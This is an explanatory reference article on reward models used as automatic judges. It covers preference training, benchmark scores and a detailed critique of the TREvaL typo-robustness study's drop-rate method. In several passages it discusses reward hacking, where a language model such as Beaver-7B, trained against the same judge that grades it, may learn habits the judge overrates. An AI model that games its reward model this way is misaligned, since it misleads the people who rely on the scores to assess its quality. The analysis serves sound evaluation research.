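# Reward models as judges of response quality: their reliability and their own sensitivity to surface perturbations

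## Reward models and how they are used to judge responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models in place of human raters because training involves scoring far more responses than people can read. They usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model on records of which responses people, or other judges, preferred.

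Reward models are used to train language models and to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its average score. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists some related uses, such as curating training data and best-of-N selection, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For evaluation, a researcher can have a reward model score a language model's answers to a set of prompts instead of paying people to do it.

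This reference is about the second job, measurement. In training, the language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores high, a failure known as reward hacking. In measurement, nobody optimises against the scores, but any error in them directly affects the published result. Below, a *judge* is any automatic evaluator of responses, and the *tested model* is the language model whose answers the judge scores.

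### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a label for the better one. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label can come from a person, from another language model or from a check against a known answer. The standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*, rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

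P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. (Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives the second form.) Equal scores mean a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 means 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). For a single pair that quantity is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

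Only differences between scores enter the formula. Take three responses to one prompt, with invented scores:

| Response | Score | Score plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 11 |
| C | −1 | 9 |

In both columns, the probability is 0.73 that A beats B, 0.88 that B beats C, and 0.95 that A beats C. Preference data therefore cannot distinguish the two columns, so the zero point is arbitrary. This makes ratios and percentages of scores arbitrary too. The drop from A's score to B's is 50% in the first column and about 8% in the second. The drop rate, a percentage measure of robustness that the next section examines, has the same problem.

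The formula leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score on another would not change the training loss. A single network scores all the prompts, and its score levels are probably not random from one prompt to the next, but the training objective does not constrain how the levels for different prompts relate.

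The method in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) needs a target score for each response. Preference data contain no such scores and define no zero point, so the paper uses invented targets that are symmetric around zero, with a fixed gap between chosen and rejected responses.

Some developers instead train the network to predict ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, so that a score of zero has a defined meaning. The scores also reflect disagreement among raters, which is large. In a dataset with several ratings per response, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the examples. Preference labels vary too. In a second dataset, annotators gave opposite verdicts on 46% of the pairs. Some apparent errors by reward models therefore reflect disagreement among people.

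### Kinds of reward model

The oldest design is the classifier, also called a discriminative or scalar reward model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) describes it as a language model with a linear layer that outputs a score. It gives one number per response, and the same input always gets the same number.

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan et al., 2026) defines this output as a stretch of reasoning (a rubric, a check of the solution or a critique) followed by a verdict on which of two responses is better. The verdict doesn't score either response alone, so producing numerical scores requires a separate method. *RMGAP* (2026) uses three. The first takes the average log-probability that the model answers "YES" when asked whether a response is good. The second asks for a whole number from 1 to 10 and records a 5 if three attempts yield no readable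 score, so a formatting failure counts as a mediocre grade. The third shuffles four responses, asks the model to rank them and awards from 4 points for the best down to 1 for the worst. The resulting scores are hardly comparable with each other or with a classifier's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The trained model still defines an implicit reward. This reward is proportional to the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model from which training started. The full expression also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which is the same free per-prompt constant as before. Users drop this term because it cancels when they compare two answers to the same prompt.

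All of these score a finished response, whereas process reward models score each step in a chain of reasoning, so a wrong step gets a low score even if the final answer is right. Process reward models matter mostly for mathematics and similar tasks, and the robustness tests discussed here rarely involve them.

The last type of judge is a general-purpose language model that is given grading instructions but has no special training for the role. The distinction between these prompted judges and generative reward models is not sharp, and benchmarks often list the two together. Malik and colleagues tested several prompted judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They asked each judge to pick the best of four answers and, separately, to rate answers one at a time, then reported whichever setting worked better. A prompted judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on its instructions.

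### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. Random guessing would score 50%. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant in the scores, which is an advantage, but it also doesn't depend on the gap between the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

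The first dedicated benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Each example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Ai2 sorted the examples into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) counts 2,985 prompts and describes their sources. Many of the chat pairs come from two existing tests of chatbots, and others from a set of deliberately misleading examples. The coding pairs match correct programs with buggy ones. The safety pairs include requests that a model should refuse and others that it should not.

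RewardBench scores have since approached the maximum. A classifier with 8 billion parameters scored 97.8% in the tests that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. More seriously, high scores had become uninformative well before that. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open models, a rise from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 derived from the same base model or from very similar training data. Some of those data overlapped with the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of one popular model removed 4,957 training pairs that matched RewardBench prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in RLHF.

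### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers now report results on several benchmarks side by side. A September 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues used five: RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists specialised benchmarks for instruction following, images, retrieval and agents, and adds its own for law.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, the direct successor to RewardBench, from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above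 every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones. When RewardBench 2 was released, models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one that contains a planted error, and varies the styling of both. In the hard setting, the wrong answer has the more polished presentation. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1% in this setting, worse than chance, while its 2025 successor with 8 billion scored 93.5%. The training data seem to explain much of the earlier model's weakness, since *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 42.4% for a much smaller model trained on the earlier Skywork preference set.

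The table gives some published scores, including GPT-4o's as a historical reference point. The Open Rubric System (OpenRS), from *Open Rubric System* (2026), guides a language model judge with written criteria. The figures for the Nemotron generative reward model come from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
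| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, 40M pairs) | Classifier | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenRS with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Language model with rubric | 85.8 | 92.7 | 89.4 | *Open Rubric System* |
| OpenRS with gpt-oss-120b | Language model with rubric | 85.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 | *Open Rubric System* |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B | Generative | – | 87.3 | 87.4 (subset) | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
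| GPT-4o (2024) | Prompted | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | Liu and colleagues |

Small differences between the rows mean little. A judge that reads both responses together has an easier task than one that scores each alone, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns against directly comparing the two kinds of RM-Bench score. Claims of record scores also need checking. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *RightDiff* that their generative model beats all open-source reward models, with 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. Their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores more than ten points higher on RewardBench and almost twenty points higher on RM-Bench.

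Today's judges are much better than those of 2024 at telling good answers from bad ones. They are still clearly weakest at judging precise instruction following. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests this, the Skywork model scores 67.8% and OpenRS with DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 57.1%.

These benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-N selection quite well, but they are much less predictive for RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers that each model selected. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models with similar benchmark results, one of which caused a collapse in quality in the language model trained on its verdicts. Best-of-N selection is the better guide for measurement because it doesn't involve training a model against the judge. However, both best-of-N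 selection and the benchmarks in the table only compare answers to the same prompt, while a robustness test compares scores across two versions of a prompt.

### Surface perturbations and the basic robustness test

A surface perturbation is a change to the form of a text that is meant to preserve its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 28 transformations, most of them surface perturbations. The examples below show the main families, mostly applied to the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean."

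| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | "ocean" becomes "pcean" |
| Punctuation and spacing | "ocean." becomes "ocean ." |
| Rewording | "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." |
| Look-alike characters | a Cyrillic "е" replaces the Latin "e" |
| Empty additions | "and true is true", repeated at the end |
| Layout | a final answer moves from a box to a line under a heading |
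| Code style | a variable called "values" becomes "A" |

These transformations are meant to preserve meaning, but some can change it. Adding spaces around punctuation cannot alter what a question asks, while paraphrasing it automatically or deleting a random word can. For several of their automatic methods, Wu and colleagues therefore kept only the results that scored close enough to the original on a text-similarity measure. The amount of change also matters. Their letter-swapping transformation affects half of all words, a good deal more than ordinary careless typing does.

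Zang and colleagues also distinguish accidental noise in what users write from variation in how models style their answers. The basic robustness test concerns noise in users' writing. An experimenter makes a perturbed copy of each prompt in a clean set, collects the tested model's answers to both versions, and scores all the answers with a reward model. If the average score is lower for the perturbed prompts, the experimenter concludes that the tested model is fragile, and treats a larger drop as a sign of greater fragility.

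Wu and colleagues tested reward models without involving a tested model. They took existing responses, altered the text that the reward model reads, and checked whether the ranking changed. In the basic test, typos in the prompt can lower the score in two ways at once. The tested model may write a worse answer, and the reward model may give a lower score to an equally good answer if the experimenter also passes it the perturbed prompt.

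## What a falling reward score measures when the prompt is perturbed

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, ran the clearest example of the basic robustness test, using a method they call TREvaL. Their main result is that fine-tuning makes language models less robust. When they perturbed the prompts, the average reward score fell by 7.81% for Llama-7B, which had no fine-tuning, and by 10.98% for Beaver-7B, which had two stages of fine-tuning.

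Both figures have the two weaknesses introduced in the previous section. The perturbed prompt itself may change the judge's score, and the zero point of the judge's scale is arbitrary.

### The TREvaL experiment

Wang and colleagues objected to robustness tests that count correct answers. A typo may damage a model's understanding without making it switch from the right option to a wrong one, and a one-word answer shows little of what a language model can do. They wanted questions that call for longer answers, but such questions have no answer key, so they used a reward model to grade the answers.

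They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries people typed into Google, and perturbed each in three ways. Misspelling inserts, deletes or replaces letters. Swapping exchanges nearby words. Synonym substitution replaces words with supposed equivalents. They applied each method at three strengths, nominally altering 10%, 20% and 33% of the sentence.

The strengths are not comparable across methods. In the paper's example, the weakest swapping and the weakest synonym substitution leave "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" unchanged, presumably because a tenth of eight words is less than one word. The weakest misspelling gives "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?", and the strongest gives "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?", which has more errors than people are likely to make by accident. Misspelling accounts for about 84%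 of Llama-7B's average drop and two-thirds of Beaver-7B's.

Three of the seven tested models were built in sequence. Llama-7B is a Meta model trained only to predict text. Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after RLHF. The other four models belong to Meta's later Llama 2 family. The Beaver reward model judged helpfulness, and a companion cost model judged harmfulness, giving higher scores to more harmful answers. Both judges come from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group that made Beaver.

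For each condition, the drop rate is

(average clean score − average perturbed score) / average clean score.

Averaging it over the nine combinations of method and strength gives the last column below.

| Tested model | Training | Average reward on clean prompts | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Pretraining only | 22.6 | 7.81% |
| Alpaca-7B | Llama-7B plus supervised fine-tuning | 37.2 | 7.80% |
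| Beaver-7B | Alpaca-7B plus RLHF | 43.2 | 10.98% |
| Llama2-7B | Pretraining only | 50.2 | 4.89% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 60.8 | 5.41% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 62.5 | 6.26% |
| Llama2-chat-70B | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 63.6 | 5.02% |

The pattern is less regular than the headline result. Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B have the same average drop, so supervised fine-tuning made no difference and the whole increase in that family comes at the RLHF stage. In the Llama 2 family, the 7B chat model has a larger average drop than Llama2-7B only because of one of the nine conditions, the strongest misspelling, where its score fell by 20.7% and Llama2-7B's by 11.2%. Over the other eight conditions, the chat model has the smaller average drop, 3.5% against 4.1%.

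A model whose score drops more can also still give better answers than one whose score drops less. In all nine conditions, Beaver-7B scored highest, followed by Alpaca-7B and then Llama-7B. If the reward model's scores are accurate, Beaver is still the best of the three for someone who makes a lot of typos.

The harmlessness results differ between model families. Average cost rose by about 7.5% for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B and fell by 0.9% for Llama-7B, so in that family the fine-tuned models again look more fragile. In the Llama 2 family, the pretrained model's cost rose most, by 6.2%, compared with 1% or less for the chat models. Wang and colleagues give these figures less weight because they did not design the perturbations to provoke harmful answers.

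### Two effects in one number

TREvaL applies the same judge to both sets of answers and describes this as a consistent standard, but both parts of the judge's input change. The judge scores the original answer with the clean prompt and the new answer with the perturbed prompt.

Write x for the clean prompt and y for the tested model's answer to it. Write x′ for the perturbed prompt, y′ for the answer to that, and R for the judge's score. Adding and subtracting R(x, y′), the score of the new answer next to the clean prompt, splits the drop:

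R(x, y) − R(x′, y′) = [R(x, y) − R(x, y′)] + [R(x, y′) − R(x′, y′)].

The first bracket is the *answer effect*. It compares the two answers under the same prompt, which is what a robustness test is meant to measure. The other bracket is the *judge effect*, the change in score when the answer stays the same and only the prompt shown to the judge changes. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge, and for averages over many prompts as well as for a single prompt.

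Preference training shapes these two quantities differently because it leaves a free constant for each prompt. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) quotes the formal version from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), in which two reward functions are equivalent if their difference is some function f(x) of the prompt alone. Replacing R with R + f in the split leaves the answer effect unchanged, because f(x) appears in both of its scores and cancels. The judge effect changes by f(x) − f(x′), which could be any number.

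Suppose a judge subtracts 5 points from every answer to a misspelled prompt. The penalty would change neither the training loss nor the ranking accuracy, but in a robustness test, a language model's score would drop 5 points even if its answers stayed the same. Real reward models probably don't apply such a uniform penalty, but Wu and colleagues showed that leading ones react to small changes in their input.

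There is another way to make the split, which starts by changing the prompt next to the old answer:

R(x, y) − R(x′, y′) = [R(x, y) − R(x′, y)] + [R(x′, y) − R(x′, y′)].

The two versions agree only if altering the prompt changes the judge's score by the same amount for both answers. When they disagree, the version with the clean prompt is usually better because it scores the answers against what the user wanted to know.

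The exception is a perturbation that makes the prompt unreadable. The best reply may then be a request for clarification, which looks like a poor answer when judged against the clean prompt. In one TREvaL example, Llama2-chat-7B apologised for not understanding a badly garbled question about the "rainbow bridge" and asked for more context. The judge gave this reply 15.8 even when it was scored against the garbled question. For perturbations this strong, neither the clean prompt nor the perturbed one is an entirely fair standard.

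### Why the judge effect can have either sign

The judge effect is positive when the same answer scores lower next to the perturbed prompt, which makes the tested model look more fragile than it is. The judge may have learned to associate sloppy text with poor quality, so it gives lower scores when a conversation contains errors. Or it may fail to connect the prompt with the answer. If a user types "vejonica" and the tested model correctly guesses "Veronica", a judge that misses the connection will treat a good answer as off topic.

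A negative judge effect hides damage, and the most worrying cause is that the judge and the tested model misread the prompt in the same way. Suppose a typo makes a question about one thing look like a question about another, and the tested model answers the wrong question. A judge that sees the perturbed prompt and misreads it too will find the answer relevant and score it well, even though it is plainly irrelevant to the clean prompt.

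Suppose the original answer scores 40 with the clean prompt, while the mistaken answer scores 15 with the clean prompt and 30 with the perturbed one. The answer effect is 25 and the judge effect is −15, so the experimenter sees a drop of only 10 and misses more than half of the damage.

How often this happens depends on how models handle garbled words. Moffett and Dhingra point out in *Close or Cloze?* that it is unclear when language models recover the original word and when they rely on the surrounding context. The test still works if two models both recover "veronica", but if they both guess from context, they may well make the same wrong guess, particularly if they learned from the same text.

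The judge in TREvaL shares a base model, LLaMA-7B, with three of the tested models: Llama-7B, Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B. According to *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes how PKU-Alignment built Beaver, the developers started their reward and cost models from LLaMA-7B's weights. The judge is therefore more likely to misread a prompt in the same way as these three models, although nobody has measured how often this happens. If it is common, perturbations damage these models' answers more than their drop rates suggest.

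The perturbation can also change the question. The TREvaL code takes its synonym method from BERT-Attack, which uses a small language model to propose replacement words, and some of the proposals are not synonyms. One of the perturbed prompts asks about a scholar who died in 115 CE, when the original said 1131. A correct answer to the new question will be wrong for the original one. In the split, this appears as an answer effect, although the perturbation introduced the error and the tested model made no mistake.

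### An example with a missing score

TREvaL's case study of the "veronica" question shows how much the missing score matters. Beaver-7B's answer to the clean prompt described Veronica as a female given name of Latin origin meaning "true image", a short form of "Veronica Angela or Veronica Mary", and also a surname. The judge scored this answer 42.3.

Synonym substitution then turned the prompt into "what is the meaning that veronica in english?" Beaver-7B again described Veronica as a female given name of Latin origin, meaning "true image" and also used as a surname. It left out only the claim about short forms, which is doubtful anyway. The score fell by 10.4 points, or about 25%, to 31.9.

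The preprint gives no score for the new answer next to the clean prompt. Without it, the 10.4 points could divide in any of these ways:

| Hypothetical score of new answer with clean prompt | Answer effect | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|
| 42.3 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 37.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 31.9 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 27.9 | 14.4 | −4.0 |

The similarity of the two answers makes a substantial judge effect plausible but doesn't prove it, because the new answer is about half as long (19 words against 37) and the judge may score longer answers higher.

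The scores for other versions of the prompt are just as hard to interpret. For "vejonica", Beaver-7B described a village in Serbia with about 200 inhabitants. The judge gave this answer 30.6, only 1.3 points less than a nearly unchanged answer to the question the user had meant to ask. The judge may have misread "Vejonica" as a place, as Beaver-7B did, or it may have penalised the ungrammatical "meaning that veronica". One more call to the judge for each answer would have distinguished these explanations, and a later section describes how to build such checks into a test.

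### Percentages and the zero point

Even if the judge effect were zero, the drop rate would still depend on the arbitrary zero of the scoring scale.

Wang and colleagues write that absolute scores don't measure robustness, because reward models learn from rankings, and conclude that only the drop rate does. But the same objection applies to the drop rate, because its denominator is an absolute score.

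The published scores for the strongest misspelling show how much this choice matters. The last column below, which is not in the TREvaL paper, is recalculated after adding 50 to every score, a change that leaves all preferences between answers unchanged.

| Tested model | Clean | Misspelled | Fall in points | Drop rate | Drop rate after adding 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 30.5% | 9.5% |
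| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 27.7 | 9.5 | 25.5% | 10.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 28.4 | 14.8 | 34.3% | 15.9% |

Llama-7B looks more fragile than Alpaca-7B on the published scale, but less fragile after the shift. Adding any constant above about 16 reverses the order. Beaver-7B has the largest drop in both columns, so that result does not depend on the shift.

Wang and colleagues say that they normalised the published scores but give no formula. The raw scores must look quite different, since the usage example on the model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, shows a score of about −11.4. When raw scores are negative, the drop rate can have the wrong sign. A fall from −11.4 to −12.4 gives a drop rate of 1 / (−11.4), or −8.8%, which looks like an improvement.

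Some training recipes anchor the scores. *Safe RLHF* describes an optional penalty on the square of each score, which pulls scores towards zero. The paper lists a weight of 0.01 for this penalty in the second and third versions of the reward model, but 0 in the first, which TREvaL used. Even with the penalty, the drop rate would not have been a meaningful percentage, because zero would have been near a typical score rather than the score of an answer with no value.

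The cost model differs because its developers also trained it on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. It classifies an answer as harmful if the raw cost is above zero and harmless if it is below. TREvaL's normalisation seems to have removed this boundary, since all of its average costs lie between about 25 and 41, and the harmless definition of "Veronica" has a cost of 20.2.

Reporting falls in points instead of percentages avoids the problem of the zero. In TREvaL, this moves Llama-7B from the second-largest drop of the seven models to the smallest. Averaged over the nine conditions, Llama-7B falls by 1.8 points, Alpaca-7B by 2.9, Beaver-7B by 4.7 and the Llama 2 models by 2.4 to 3.9. These results strengthen the claim that fine-tuned models lose more, but contradict the claim that the Llama 2 family is more robust than Llama-7B.

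Measuring the fall in points can also make a model with poor answers look robust, because its score has little room to fall. Llama-7B's average score on clean prompts was 22.6. The judge gave 26.7 to a Beaver-7B response that answered a garbled question about computer crime by saying that croquet uses nine hoops. If Llama-7B's ordinary answers are typically no better than this by the judge's standards, its small fall in points is weak evidence of robustness.

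A difference in prompt format also weakens the comparison between families. The Llama, Alpaca and Beaver models received each question inside a conversation template, but Wang and colleagues simplified the format for Llama 2, which had been confusing the roles of user and assistant. For the one clean question they show in both formats, Llama2-chat-7B's answer scored 73 with the plain question and 52.3 with the template. The two answers differ, so this gap also mixes the answer effect with the judge effect, and it is larger than any average fall in the experiment.

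### The choice of prompts and judge

To exclude questions with short factual answers, Wang and colleagues had Beaver-7B answer about 5,600 questions, ranked the questions by the length of its answers and kept 1,000. This is a reasonable way to select open questions, but it is not neutral between the tested models.

Answer length depends partly on chance, so a model may write a paragraph for one wording of a question and a sentence for another. Selecting on length favours questions whose clean wording happened to get a long answer from Beaver-7B. Any rewording, even a harmless one, will then tend to get a shorter answer, an effect called regression to the mean. It affects other models only to the extent that their answers are long for the same questions, so it should inflate Beaver-7B's drop the most.

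The case studies suggest that the judge gives shorter answers lower scores. Beaver-7B's original answer to the question about computer crime was a detailed list of five measures, which scored 91.7. When the words in the question were swapped around, it gave a brief list of five sensible measures, which scored 40.8. For the question about the scholar who died in 1131, one perturbed prompt led Beaver-7B to invent a long autobiography that never names the scholar, which scored 59.3. The two-word answer "Al-Battani" scored 25.9. Both answers are wrong (the question seems to describe Omar Khayyam), but the longer one scored more than twice as high.

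There is also little reason to expect this judge to be good at checking facts. *Safe RLHF* reports a ranking accuracy of 78% on test data from the first round of training. Most of the prompts in that round came from safety datasets, and they differ in kind from questions typed into a search engine.

A more serious concern is that Beaver-7B was very likely trained against the same judge that TREvaL uses to grade it. *TREvaL*'s code instructions specify version 1.0 of the Beaver reward and cost models as the judges. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* lists the same two models under Beaver 1.0, and according to the reward model's own card, it is used to make Beaver more helpful. In each round of *Safe RLHF*, the developers trained a reward model and a cost model, then adjusted the language model against them. The TREvaL preprint doesn't state which version of Beaver it tested, but it appeared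 a month before the paper that presented versions 2 and 3.

PKU-Alignment was more careful when it compared successive versions of Beaver. It trained a separate pair of reward and cost models for the comparison, using data from all three rounds, and also used human raters and GPT-4. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) is less strict and uses the version 1.0 reward model both to train and to evaluate language models.

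Training against the judge could distort the drop rate through reward hacking if it taught Beaver-7B habits that the judge overrates. *BeaverTails* (2023), which TREvaL cites as the source of its judge, shows that the scores of Alpaca-7B's answers rose after this kind of training. If garbled prompts disrupt the overrated habits, Beaver-7B's score will fall more than the quality of its answers does.

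The published scores fit this account. Beaver-7B leads Alpaca-7B by 6.0 points on clean prompts but by only 0.7 under the strongest misspelling, so nearly all the benefit of RLHF disappears. But the scores fit equally well with a real improvement that misspelling mostly undoes. Human raters put the third version of Beaver 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness on the Elo scale used in chess, so this kind of training probably did more than exploit the judge. Deciding between the two explanations would require a judge that wasn't used to train Beaver.

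### The authors' evidence and later work

Wang and colleagues list as limitations that any reward model is to some degree misaligned with human intentions and that stronger ones will appear. They add that their questions were limited in number and range, and their perturbations in kind and strength. They do not list the possibility that the reward model itself reacts to the perturbed prompt. The abstract of the journal version, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), repeats the finding about fine-tuning and mentions no test of the reward model.

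The preprint offers one piece of evidence beyond the drop rates. Wang and colleagues made small changes to the parameters of Llama-7B, Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B and plotted how the models responded. The steeper this plot, called a loss landscape, the more harm a small change does. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models become more fragile with each stage of training.

This analysis isn't clear independent evidence that fine-tuning makes models fragile, so it doesn't resolve doubts about the judge. The text describes Llama-7B as having "considerably lower flatness" than Alpaca-7B, and Alpaca-7B as having lower flatness than Beaver-7B. That would make Beaver-7B the flattest and so the most stable of the three, but the paper's conclusion is the opposite, so the wording is probably a slip. Even with the slip corrected, the landscapes don't match the drop rates very well, because Llama-7B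 and Alpaca-7B have different landscapes but almost identical average drop rates. Sensitivity to parameter changes is also a different property from sensitivity to typos.

Research since 2023 affects both parts of the split. Wu and colleagues and Zang and colleagues have tested reward models directly, and language models have become hard to confuse with typos. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that many models keep much of their performance even when the letters in nearly every word are shuffled so much that people can hardly read the text.

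When a tested model copes this well, the answer effect of an ordinary typo should be close to zero, so any judge effect makes up most of the measured drop. An old or easily disturbed reward model is therefore a riskier judge for today's language models than for those of 2023, whose answers often did get much worse.

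## What a judge should ignore and what it should notice

If a perturbation changes what the prompt asks, the same answer may deserve a different score, so a change in the judge's score is not always a mistake. Experimenters have to decide which perturbations should change the score before they attribute a change to judge error.

### Invariance and discrimination

As before, R(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x. Write x̃ and ỹ for the same prompt and answer after a surface perturbation, which may alter only one of them. (ỹ is an altered copy of y, whereas y′ in the previous section was a new answer.)

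- A judge has *score invariance* if R(x̃, ỹ) = R(x, y) whenever the perturbation preserves the meaning and the quality of the answer.
- It has *ranking invariance* if such a perturbation never changes the order of two answers a and b to the same prompt, so that R(x̃, ã) > R(x̃, b̃) exactly when R(x, a) > R(x, b).
- It has *discrimination* if R(x, a) > R(x, b) whenever a really is the better answer to x. The prompt can vary too: if a answers prompt x but not prompt z, then R(x, a) should exceed R(z, a).

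No real judge meets these conditions exactly, so tests measure how often or how badly a judge fails them. Exact score invariance implies ranking invariance because unchanged scores keep their order. Approximate score invariance doesn't guarantee this, since a perturbation that can move each score by up to 0.1 can reverse the ranking of any two responses whose scores are less than 0.2 apart.

A judge that gives every answer a 5 is perfectly invariant in both senses but useless, so Wu and colleagues insist on reporting a measure of quality alongside any measure of robustness. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will look very stable when typos are added, since typos hardly affect length, but it will be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Discrimination isn't enough by itself either, because a judge can put every pair of answers in the right order and still give misleading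 scores in a robustness test.

### Why a drop-rate test needs score invariance

Suppose that a tested model copes perfectly with typos and gives the same good answer, A, to the clean and the misspelled prompt. B is a worse answer that someone else wrote. Two imaginary judges score both answers next to both prompts:

| | A, clean | B, clean | A, misspelled | B, misspelled | Order of A and B | Drop rate for A |
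|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Unchanged | 25% |
| Judge 2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Reversed | 1.7% |

Judge 1 applies a uniform penalty like the one imagined in the previous section. It passes a test of ranking invariance, yet a model appears to lose a quarter of its score even though nothing is wrong with its responses. Judge 2 fails the ranking test but would do far less damage here, and its main weakness is that it barely distinguishes A from B.

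Ranking more answers at once would not reveal Judge 1's penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that such a penalty cancels out of rankings of any length.

Ranking accuracy also appears to be a poor guide to comparisons across prompts in real reward models. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without this information had slightly higher ranking accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each model picked the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, human ratings were 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, for the responses picked by the model without the information. Removing differences in score level between prompts also made the selections of six existing reward models worse, so those differences aren't just noise.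 The pools contained different questions rather than clean and misspelled copies of one question, so the experiment doesn't show how far a typo moves the score level.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) comes closer to measuring a judge effect directly. The experiment changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and had a reward model score the same response with both versions. Scores were systematically higher with the white and male versions. Responses written for the white version scored 0.331 higher with it than with the black version, and responses written for the black version still scored 0.153 higher with the white one. These figures are equivalent to a shift of 0.242 that applies to all responses, which a ranking test would miss entirely, plus a bonus of 0.089 for a response paired with its own prompt.

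Wu and colleagues define an ideal judge as one that gives equivalent inputs similar scores, but they had a good reason to test rankings. Few transformations preserve quality exactly, and a fair deduction that applies equally to both answers doesn't affect their ranking. However, a ranking test also misses unfair deductions that apply equally to both. They found that some transformations drastically change the raw scores without much effect on ranking accuracy.

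### Hard cases

Whether a feature of an answer is irrelevant depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines a distractor as a feature that makes no difference under the stated criterion. Sloppy layout is a distractor for a judge of factual accuracy but not for a judge of overall quality.

**Typos.** A judge should not lower an answer's score for typos in the prompt if the question is still clear, because the user's spelling doesn't make the answer worse. It can reasonably penalize typos in the answer itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". A reward model scored it −7.6, and a corrected version −5.6. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that a rater prefers the corrected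 version. That penalty seems fair, or even lenient, but a judge of overall quality should not let spelling outweigh a serious factual mistake.

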